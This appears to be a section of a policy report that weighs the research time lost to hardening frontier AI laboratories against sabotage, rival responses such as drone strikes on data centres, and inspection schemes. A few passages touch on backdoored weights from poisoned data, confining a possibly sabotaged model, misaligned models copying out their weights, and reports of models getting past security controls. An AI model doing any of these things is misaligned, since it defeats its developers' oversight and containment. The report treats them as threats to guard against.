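The model is the hardest thing to replace. A laboratory can reinstall an operating system in an hour, but producing new weights requires repeating the training, which may take months. A digital fingerprint will show whether the weights have changed since staff recorded it, but not whether they were sound then. If the laboratory keeps the old model, it has to confine it and check its work, as it would with an employee who might be a saboteur. Retraining removes changes that an intruder made directly to the weights, but if the attacker poisoned the training data, a new model trained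 on the same data could learn the same backdoor.

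## Weighing the time hardening costs against the delay it prevents

Hardening slows a project even if nobody attacks it. Researchers wait for approvals, work without familiar tools and lose days when they move to a new network. A project could therefore lose more time to its own precautions than it would have lost to sabotage. Judging whether it would requires comparing the expected delay that hardening prevents with the research time lost to hardening, and there is very little evidence about how much time is lost.

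### What is known about lost research speed

The table lists six ways in which hardening takes time. Only the figure for encryption comes from a published test.

| Cause of lost time | Best public figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on AI chips | 1 to 7.5 per cent less output | Manufacturer's test |
| No open internet or outside tools | Productivity below half of normal | Claim by an industry association |
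| Code review and signing | No figure found | Expert opinion |
| Training confined to one site | No figure found | Warning in the SL5 draft |
| Money and power | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites, no figure found for power | Expert estimate |
| Moving to the new network | One to 12 months from start to finish | Targets and forecasts |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares servers with and without the company's protection for data and weights in use. The servers ran a large open model and handled between 4 and 256 requests at a time. The protection reduced their output by 1 to 7.5 per cent across the 14 published results, with an average of about 4 per cent. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the results reached that level.

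The test covered a finished model answering requests, not training, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly. The protection covers groups of only up to eight chips and falls short of the SL5 draft's requirements, so the overhead of fully protected training is unknown. Research would slow by the full 4 per cent only if computing power were the sole bottleneck. A project could make up the loss by buying about 4 per cent more chips and the electricity to run them.

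South Korean finance offers the best real example of how working without the internet lowers productivity and raises expenses. After a cyberattack on three large banks in 2013, the government required financial companies to physically separate their internal networks from outside ones. Sung's 2021 article *Urgent Need to Ease Network Separation Regulations* cites the country's fintech association as saying that the rule cut productivity below 50 per cent and cost a start-up of about 25 people an extra 500 million won. That is 20 million won per employee, or roughly $17,500 at the time. The group was campaigning against the rule, and the article does not explain how the association calculated either figure.

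Accounts of how the rule slows work are more convincing than the 50 per cent figure. Asia Economy describes developers who need approval each time source code goes in or out because their data and tools are on different networks. Access Partnership's *The Network Separation Rule in South Korea* (2024), a report for an association of cloud companies, adds that staff lose time switching between networks and that firms must commission their own software because ready-made products often don't work. A column in Asia Economy, *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality*, says many developers are reluctant to work under these conditions. That reluctance would hurt an AI laboratory competing for a few hundred leading researchers more than it hurts a bank.

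Companies also had a financial reason to break the rule. Sung reports that regulators fined two large fintech companies, Toss and Kakao Pay, 37.2 million and 69.6 million won for violations. Both fines were far less than what the association said compliance cost a 25-person firm.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC), Korea's financial regulator, has called physical separation a barrier to research and development (FSC, 2024). In April 2026 it allowed cloud software on internal networks and predicted higher productivity (FSC, *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service*, 2026). A month later it let 49 large companies apply for one-year exemptions so that they could use advanced AI and cloud tools for cyber defence. *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (FSC, 2026) also warns that easing the rules too slowly may hold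 back the industry's adoption of AI. A regulator has less reason than a lobby to exaggerate the burden of its own rule, but the FSC gives no figure for how much the rule slows work.

An AI laboratory would probably lose less from an air gap than a Korean fintech firm. It can run its own models inside the gap, while a bank has to get them from outside. It may also have no customers to serve from the isolated network. But its researchers depend on outside code and published papers. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on secure rooms for AI work, leaves to future research whether such conditions change productivity by 20 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of ten.

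Code review would probably cause the most delay in the work closest to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who normally tries ten small changes in an afternoon would have to get each one tested and signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, and expects several people to approve any code before it runs. The SL5 draft lets unreviewed code run in confinement elsewhere on the network, which should save a lot of time, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much.

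Confining training to one site delays large models most. Suppose a project has two equal data centres and would normally spread a three-month training run across both. On one site, the run takes six months. The other site can still do useful experiments, so the project slows by much less than half, but its next large model is finished three months late.

Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That includes the data centres themselves, much of which a project would have had to pay for anyway. Only the extra cost of security takes money away from research, and Nevo does not estimate it separately.

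Estimates of how long the move takes vary because they assume different starting points. The Institute for Security and Technology's profile of the task force's director, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives a target of one to three months for a prepared laboratory, while the SL5 draft gives six. Dean forecasts that moving from SL3 to SL5 protection for weights would take about 12 months, even with top-priority government support. The project need not lose most of that time, because researchers can keep working on the old network while others build the new one. If a quarter of the work stopped during a four-month switch, the project would lose one month.

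Some preparation takes almost none of researchers' time. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* proposes that a laboratory's head of security lay extra network cables for later use and record, with consent, which websites staff rely on. By contrast, Lisa Thiergart said in the talk *Security* that getting leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert would be extremely hard because none of them want to go. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by allowing offices in cities.

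### The break-even point

Suppose a project has T months of work left at its normal speed, and hardening costs it a fraction s of that speed. The work then takes T ÷ (1 − s) months, so the extra time is:

T ÷ (1 − s) − T = T × s ÷ (1 − s)

The project also loses M months of work while it moves. If D is the expected delay that hardening prevents, hardening saves time on average when:

T × s ÷ (1 − s) + M < D

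In the earlier example, the expected delay was 1.2 months for the unhardened project and 0.12 for the hardened one, so D is 1.08 months. The table applies this to a project with 18 months of work left. The slowdowns are illustrative, as are the attack probabilities behind D.

| Loss of speed | Months lost, no moving time | Months lost, one month of moving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 1.18 |
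| 5% | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 19 |

If the project loses no time in moving, hardening that slows work by 5 per cent adds 0.95 months but prevents slightly more delay than that, for a net saving of only about four days. A 10 per cent slowdown adds 2.0 months, which is more than the delay prevented. The break-even point is a slowdown of 5.7 per cent. If the project loses a month in moving, hardening takes more time than it saves even with a 1 per cent slowdown.

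Hardening can therefore slow work only slightly before it adds more delay than it prevents. If the 4 per cent overhead in the chipmaker's test carried over fully to research, encryption alone would add 0.75 months, more than two thirds of the delay that the whole hardening programme prevents. At the 50 per cent loss claimed in South Korea, the project would take twice as long.

In the 10 per cent case, a rival could delay the project more by frightening its leaders into hardening it than by attacking it unhardened. Hardening takes 2.0 months and leaves an expected delay of 0.12 months from sabotage, a total of 2.12 months. Without hardening, the expected delay is only 1.2 months. The rival would gain the extra delay without risking retaliation or revealing its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this effect.

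A project that cared only about its average delay would choose the expected loss of 1.2 months over the slowdown from hardening. It could still adopt the measures that barely affect researchers. In the earlier power example, keeping a spare component on site prevented 1.65 months of expected delay, and storing one does not slow anyone's experiments. A laboratory should therefore apply the test to each measure separately, starting with the one that slows research least, and recalculate the remaining risk before adding the next.

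### When the answer changes

Hardening is more worthwhile when a successful attack would cause a longer delay. In the example, hardening cuts the chance of a successful attack from 30 to 3 per cent, so it prevents 0.27 months of expected delay for every month of delay a successful attack would cause. To justify a 10 per cent slowdown over 18 months, a successful attack would have to delay the project by more than 7.4 months. With a month of moving time added, the threshold rises to more than 11 months. The public record contains no clear case of an attack causing a delay of even six months.

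Preventing an attack could still be worth that much time if the attack would have come at the wrong moment. Thiergart warned in *Security* that a laboratory sabotaged just as automated research takes off might never catch up, although nobody knows how quickly it would have to recover. A project that believed this might accept almost any slowdown to prevent an attack. But the slowdown is dangerous for the same reason, because two months lost to hardening could also let a rival automate its research first.

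Expecting more attacks also strengthens the case for hardening, though less so if the first attack prompts repairs. If the project expected two independent attacks in the 18 months, hardening would prevent 2.16 months of delay, just enough to justify the 10 per cent slowdown.

The same percentage slowdown adds more months to a longer project. If hardening slows a 36-month project by 5 per cent, it adds 1.9 months, which is more than it saves if only one attack is expected. If two are expected, hardening saves slightly more time than it adds, as it did for the 18-month project. With six months left, even a 10 per cent slowdown adds only 0.67 months.

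This favours preparing early and switching late. But a late switch doesn't protect against attacks in the months before it, and it gives rivals more time to get inside. In the earlier example with pre-positioned access, the hardened project's expected loss was still 0.72 months, so hardening prevented only 0.48 months of delay. That is less than the 0.6 months lost to a 10 per cent slowdown over the last six months, or the 0.9 months lost to a 5 per cent slowdown over 18. A late switch therefore makes sense only if the laboratory can clean out its old systems.

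A project that fears losing its lead should consider the chance of losing it instead of the average delay. The next table assumes one attempted attack, which delays the project by four months if it succeeds. The hardened project also loses two months to a 10 per cent slowdown, while the rival keeps its normal pace.

| Lead over the rival | Chance of losing the lead, unhardened | Chance of losing the lead, hardened |
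|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 30% | 100% |
| 3 months | 30% | 3% |
| 5 months | 0% | 3% |

With a lead of three months, hardening is clearly the safer choice even though it makes the average delay longer. With a lead of 1.5 months, the slowdown from hardening alone lets the rival overtake. With a lead of five months, a single attack can close the gap only if hardening has already used up part of it. In this example, hardening to guard against the worst case makes sense only when the lead is between two and four months. The estimated American lead of about six months is outside that range, though a longer attack or several attacks would extend the range.

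### What the sum leaves out

Protection against theft could justify the time hardening takes, even where protection against sabotage does not. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a country is better off building its lead at 90 per cent of normal speed and keeping it than losing all of it to spies. The 10 per cent slowdown is an illustration, and the argument assumes that without hardening the rival would steal everything.

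A less extreme version shows how likely theft would have to be. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead and a 10 per cent slowdown over 18 months reduces its lead to four. Theft would wipe out whatever lead remains, and hardening cuts the chance of theft to 5 per cent. Ignoring sabotage, the hardened project has an expected lead of 3.8 months. The unhardened project does worse if its chance of suffering such a theft is above about 37 per cent:

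6 × (1 − 0.37) = about 3.8 months

A 37 per cent chance of theft within 18 months seems quite plausible for a leading American laboratory that a capable state has made a priority target. The assumption that theft would erase the whole lead is harder to accept, since a rival short of chips might not be able to exploit what it stole. Hardening also protects research methods less well than weights, because the methods take up so little space.

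Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about protecting methods. He thinks only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so the strictest controls would not have to slow everyone. He also thinks American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Developers that publish their weights, as most Chinese ones do, gain much less from preventing theft.

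Hardening may also help a laboratory contain its own AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. For instance, a hard limit on outgoing data applies whether a spy or the model is trying to copy the weights. In *Security*, Thiergart said that containment cannot hold a vastly superhuman system indefinitely but could allow time to find better solutions. This benefit is more credible after a year in which laboratories reported models getting past security controls, but nobody has quantified it.

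A serious drawback of isolation is that it reduces outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can test a public model in ways its developer did not think of, but they cannot test one that never leaves an enclave. Fewer people could also warn the public if the project became reckless. The project itself may suffer if hidden corruption goes unnoticed for longer. South Korea's separation rules, for example, blocked outside AI models until exemptions for cyber defence let companies use them to search their systems for flaws.

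*Take SCIFs, it’s dangerous to go alone* discusses secure rooms for visiting auditors. These rooms would preserve some scrutiny, but the laboratory would still choose which auditors enter and what they may publish.

### How far design can reduce the cost

Hendrycks and Khoja say that defending a project against its present vulnerabilities would "trade off heavily with competitiveness" in the near term. Their claim covers bombing and blocked chip supplies as well as hacking, so it is little evidence of how much cyber hardening alone would reduce competitiveness. It also supports their case for deterrence, which is stronger if defence makes a project much less competitive.

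The SL5 Task Force wants to show that a laboratory can reach the highest security level while staying productive and competitive, though it says this will take unprecedented coordination across the industry and with governments. The MATS research training programme's page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes work with leading laboratories on cost-optimised designs. No laboratory has yet run frontier research under the full SL5 design, so keeping costs low is still a goal.

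The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thiergart accepts that the extreme compartmentation typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI laboratories, so she proposes designing new controls for AI instead of copying the old ones. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how much defending projects soon would slow them, and a laboratory with several years to prepare could presumably do it with less delay. Aschenbrenner also expects sudden hardening in a crisis to slow research far more than gradual hardening would.

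Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because a laboratory can leave most of them unused until it needs them. That is reasonable for researchers' time, but the tools and buildings still cost money. He also notes that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that do not. Holding all American companies to the same security requirement would remove that disadvantage among them, but would not stop China from gaining on them all.

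AI could make some controls slow research by a much larger proportion. Suppose an experiment takes ten days and code review adds one, which reduces research speed by about 9 per cent. If AI agents cut the experiment to one day and people still need a day to review the code, the reduction rises to 50 per cent. Outside the enclaves, confining unreviewed code avoids much of this waiting. AI reviewers could help inside them, provided the laboratory has good reason to trust the models.

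A laboratory could measure its own slowdown by randomly assigning some teams to an isolated network and comparing their output with the others'. If output normally varied between teams with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, a trial would need fewer than 20 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent loss, but more than 1,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 5 per cent loss. The laboratory could soon find out whether the South Korean claim applied to it, but not whether it was losing 5 or 10 per cent, which is the difference that decides the 18-month example. Recording how long staff wait for approvals would give a finer estimate, but would miss the experiments that staff no longer attempt.

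## Anticipating a rival's response

A government that gives up on a cyberattack may still fear the project it wanted to attack. It might strike before its rival finishes hardening, work through suppliers and insiders, use physical force, harden and speed up its own project, or negotiate. Some of these responses could do more damage than the cyberattack that hardening prevented.

### Striking before the hardening is complete

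Hardening takes months or years, and a rival may notice the building work, the unusual chip orders or the sudden demand for security vetting. If it does, it will know that an attack is about to become less likely to succeed.

Without that deadline, a rival usually does better to wait. It can find out whether the project is really dangerous, and a later attack will work about as well as an early one. Now suppose that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success today and 3 per cent after hardening, as in the earlier example. If stopping a dangerous project is worth B to the rival, and any attack costs it C through retaliation and exposed methods, an early attack is worthwhile when:

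0.30 × q × B > C

Here q is the chance that the project is dangerous. The table shows how large the benefit has to be.

| Chance that the project is dangerous | Benefit needed to justify an early attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33 times the cost |
| 25% | 13 times the cost |
| 50% | 6.7 times the cost |
| 90% | 3.7 times the cost |

In each of these cases, the rival would gain by waiting if the project were not going to harden. The example assumes that the rival would find out by waiting whether the project is dangerous, and that it gets only one attempt.

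A rival that already has hidden access to a laboratory's systems has less reason to attack early. If that access kept the later chance of success at 18 per cent, a rival who thought the danger was 50 per cent likely would prefer to attack early only if the benefit exceeded 8.3 times the cost. Haste also weakens cyber operations, as Maschmeyer argued, so an early attack is mainly an option for a state that has already prepared one. A laboratory should therefore search its systems for intruders before it visibly starts to harden them.

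The rival may also be wrong about the deadline. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

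### Turning to suppliers, insiders or theft

A rival with more time can try the routes that isolation leaves open. The Americans who reportedly failed to reach North Korea's machines had probably tried to get in through its suppliers, and a state could also recruit a laboratory's staff. These routes are slow and put agents at risk of arrest. The threat of punishment does little to deter their use because, as Mueller points out, cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassination can remain covert. The project therefore has to rely on its own checks of suppliers and staff.

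A state that controls the supply of equipment a project needs can also cut it off openly, and an air gap does not protect against that. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The United States and its allies have more of this power over chips, while China has more over grid equipment and optical parts.

Theft is another fallback. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Good security would remove that option too, which could carry some risk. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

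### Using physical force

An air gap does nothing to stop a drone strike, which requires a building's location but no access to its network. Frontier data centres have known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts, so a rival can find them easily. The SL5 draft may even make a strike more effective, because it confines each weight enclave to one facility.

Iran showed in March 2026 that a state will attack data centres with weapons. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel started a war against it, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by debris from a drone that came down nearby, Help Net Security reports. The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in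 military history.

Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from the sites' own fire suppression systems, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate but the disruption to banks and consumer services as extensive. Iran hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April, and the company said full restoration would probably take months, according to the digital rights group SMEX. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed enough equipment to close a data centre for that long.

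American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Iran later threatened, but did not strike, a $30 billion site in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI and its partners.

These attacks are good evidence that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, but much weaker evidence that a state would strike a nuclear power's own territory in peacetime. Iran was already being bombed when it hit commercial cloud sites in countries that have no nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. For a project inside the United States or China, the fear of escalation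 probably protects the buildings better than concrete would. That protection is weaker abroad, and in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Some Americans nevertheless want the government to plan for strikes on China. Jacob Stokes's remarks that made headlines in September 2026 stem from *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August. Its summary recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might try to block a Chinese AGI project, a milder proposal than the headlines suggested. It also calls for diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of the resources that go into AGI.

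Stokes went further at an online event, according to a South China Morning Post report excerpted in ludditus' *Quick Luddite Notes*. He said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes. His proposal does not commit the government to anything, but it is evidence that people close to government see force as an alternative when other measures fail.

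Force also buys only limited time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Suppose a strike did destroy a share f of a country's AI chips but left the supply of new ones intact, and that the country had been on course to double its stock every year. Deliveries would restore the old stock after:

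12 × log₂(1 + f) months

Replacing the destroyed chips would take 7 months if the strike destroys half the country's stock and 11 months if it destroys 90 per cent. Even in the second case, the country would reach twice its old stock only about six months behind schedule. A single project that keeps everything at one site could lose more time. Replacement would also be slower in wartime. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other national security agencies have little slack to replace lost data centre capacity (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

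### What burial, dispersal and air defence would cost

Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground sites, air defence and drone jamming as possible protections. It calls them costly, without giving prices, and warns that they may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply.

Heat makes burial difficult. In the earlier example, a cluster the size of Project Rainier could warm all its cooling water by 20 degrees in under a minute, so an underground site would have to carry heat to the surface constantly. An attacker who destroyed the cooling equipment or transformers at the surface could stop the chips below. Burial would still protect the chips, which might be the hardest part to replace.

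Air defence has to work nearly every time. If it stopped 95 per cent of drones, each independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 would get through is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent

Even if defences stopped 99 per cent of drones, the chance of at least one getting through would still be 39 per cent. A single drone might not close a site that has spare equipment, so the spare transformer that a laboratory keeps in case of a cyberattack would also help after a drone attack.

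Dispersal limits how much one strike can destroy. If a project spreads its chips evenly over ten sites and loses three, it keeps 70 per cent of its computing power. But every site needs its own guards, power supply and vetted staff, and splitting a training run between sites can slow it down. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects a single run to need up to a gigawatt soon, so even a site handling a tenth of that run would be large and visible.

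Spreading a project across many sites to protect it from bombs can make it more vulnerable to cyber sabotage. Ten sites need more long-distance links, contractors and deliveries than one site does, and each of these could give an intruder a way in. A project that fears both kinds of attack cannot get the best protection against each, so it has to decide how far to concentrate its work.

### Hardening and racing in return

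A rival that can't attack a hardened project may copy its defenses. If it believes the other side is hardening in order to race ahead, it will probably harden its own project and try to go faster. Brundage warns that such competition rewards cutting corners on safety and security, so the rival's project might end up isolated in name only.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. Hardening uses up the project's resources even if no attack comes, and they think it also reveals what the project is for. In their account, rivals first protest, then apply limited sabotage and signal what would lead to more. If the state hardens anyway and refuses both transparency and negotiation, they say it has given "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", a phrase they don't define.

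How much a rival's decision to harden its AI project reveals about its aims depends on how likely a purely defensive state would be to do the same. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is seeking dominance. If 90 per cent of states seeking dominance would harden their projects, and 60 per cent of purely defensive states would too, seeing the rival harden should raise the government's estimate only to 39 per cent. If just 10 per cent of defensive states would harden, the estimate should rise to 79 per cent.

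A defensive state may harden for many reasons, such as keeping out criminals and spies or containing its own models. An air gap alone is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, and it becomes weaker as high security becomes normal. Refusing every form of transparency is stronger evidence, because a defensive state could usually offer some. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a state that combines hardening with this refusal, and their argument is much less convincing against hardening alone.

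In any case, their critics doubt that threats would stop a project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They add that halting a programme would hurt a state about as much as losing it to an attack. If so, a threatened state has little to gain by giving in and can be expected to harden its project instead. Hendrycks and Khoja report a similar argument from David Abecassis, that an attack would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

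Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is itself coercive. They add that threats can still be useful if they target the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, and so push the rival towards safer ones. This works only if the rival believes the safer methods would be left alone.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its projects, and deliberately make it hard for a rival to judge how advanced they are or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear agreement on what would provoke it. They also observe that most people regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as completely unacceptable. As long as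 most people think so, a government would struggle to justify going to war over a rival's air gap.

### When hardening steadies relations

Some strategists think good defences make conflict less likely. Mueller counts hardening, concealment and resilience as one of three ways to avert attacks on AI projects, alongside threats of retaliation and positive inducements such as sharing technology. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient as a way to deter conflict rather than to win the race.

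Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses, conceals and defends its own systems. A state whose project would survive an attack has less reason to attack first out of fear. Better security against theft also gives the leading state less reason to rush to use its lead before a rival copies its work.

Security measures that reassure the leading state may alarm the trailing one. If the trailing state had counted on stealing the leader's models to keep up, those measures leave it further behind.

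Mazarr compares his proposal with the Cold War, when neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, but the comparison only partly holds. A hidden missile submarine preserved a state's ability to retaliate without making the state stronger over time, whereas a hardened AI project keeps advancing behind its defences. A rival may fear that the finished system would be more like a shield, letting its owner attack safely.

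Mazarr argues that there will be no sudden moment of dominance, because AI will improve through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Most of their disagreement about hardening follows from these different forecasts. The table shows when each side is more likely to be right.

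| Condition | Hardening steadies relations | Hardening provokes a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Gradual, so a short lead gives no lasting dominance | A recursion could soon widen the lead |
| Timing | Both states harden at a similar pace | One hardens first, and quickly |
| Openness | The rival can still tell roughly what the project is doing | The project disappears from view |
| Other options | The rival can catch up or bargain | The rival sees no peaceful way to close the gap |

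On the first condition, the two governments' beliefs currently seem closer to Mazarr's view. He finds that neither is behaving as if it expected a sudden strategic defeat. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley. It also argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which might not always work. These beliefs could change quickly after a breakthrough. Nobody has tested either theory against a rival that was actually hardening its AI projects.

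### Losing sight of the other project

An isolated project is harder to spy on. A foreign agency can no longer read the laboratory's messages from a distance, and staff who are barred from travelling or publishing give away less. Agencies can still watch construction, electricity use and chip purchases, which show how much computing power a project has but not whether it has found a better algorithm or handed its research over to AI.

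Poorer intelligence leads to more missed cases and more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will start a recursion this year. If an agency would detect it 90 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one, then two out of three of its warnings are correct. If isolation cuts detection to 60 per cent and raises false alarms to 20 per cent, three out of four warnings are false, and the agency also misses 40 per cent of real cases.

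Such warnings might lead leaders to attack a harmless project if they trusted them, or to miss a dangerous one if they had learned to ignore them. Mazarr quotes an earlier essay in which he, Rehman and Mueller feared that states would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite, makes a related point about projects that outsiders cannot observe and advances that catch them unprepared.

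Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not states threaten sabotage. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but isolation still makes them worse. Sarah Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. By her reasoning, secrecy would be the most harmful part of a hardening programme.

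Secrecy is also the defence that a project can most easily give up. Spare transformers, two-person rules and signed code work even if a rival knows about them. Concealing where the clusters are or how many chips they hold protects mainly against physical strikes. Mazarr asks for both concealment and transparency, so a government following his advice would have to decide which facts to reveal. It might disclose the size of a project and the safeguards on its automated research but keep the layout of its cooling plant secret.

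### Inspecting an isolated project

Negotiation would let two governments agree on those facts. CNAS thought the prospects for it had improved after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as the incentive to negotiate, since neither side would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. Wildeford and Delaney note an obstacle at home, because opponents could say that a president who bargained under such a threat was giving in to blackmail.

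Checking compliance with an AI agreement is harder than with a nuclear one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This might help outsiders identify finished military systems, but they would still learn little about experiments inside an enclave.

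Hendrycks and Khoja mention two methods that come closer to the research itself, one of which is verifying where chips are. A chip can answer a coded question from a trusted machine, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the machine. This check usually runs over a network, which an air-gapped site does not allow. Inspectors could instead bring the trusted machine into the building, or count and seal the chips by hand.

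Their other method is to let AI help inspect data centres. For example, a model that both governments had examined could read the site's records inside the isolated network and report only whether the project had kept to the agreement. The host could read such a short answer before sending it out through a data diode, without exposing weights or research methods. But both sides would have to trust the inspecting model, and the host could feed it false records. Checking those records against independent readings from the site's electricity meters would make large deceptions harder.

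Any inspection gives the rival some of the access that hardening was meant to remove. Inspectors learn the layout of the building, and their instruments could contain hidden functions. The host could reduce the risk from instruments by asking for several identical ones, choosing one at random for use and taking another apart. It could also refuse to let any instrument connect to its research machines.

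A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wanted states to concentrate their computing power in known places and disclose how much they had and what they used it for, so that every project stayed vulnerable to the others. Mazarr would presumably accept much of the disclosure but not the vulnerability. An agreement might let each side protect its project against sabotage as long as inspectors could still see whether a recursion had begun.

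The inspections would have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. If a recursion took a year, a visit every three months would probably detect it months before it finished. If it took only weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, it could begin and end between two visits, and the governments would need continuous monitoring instruments.
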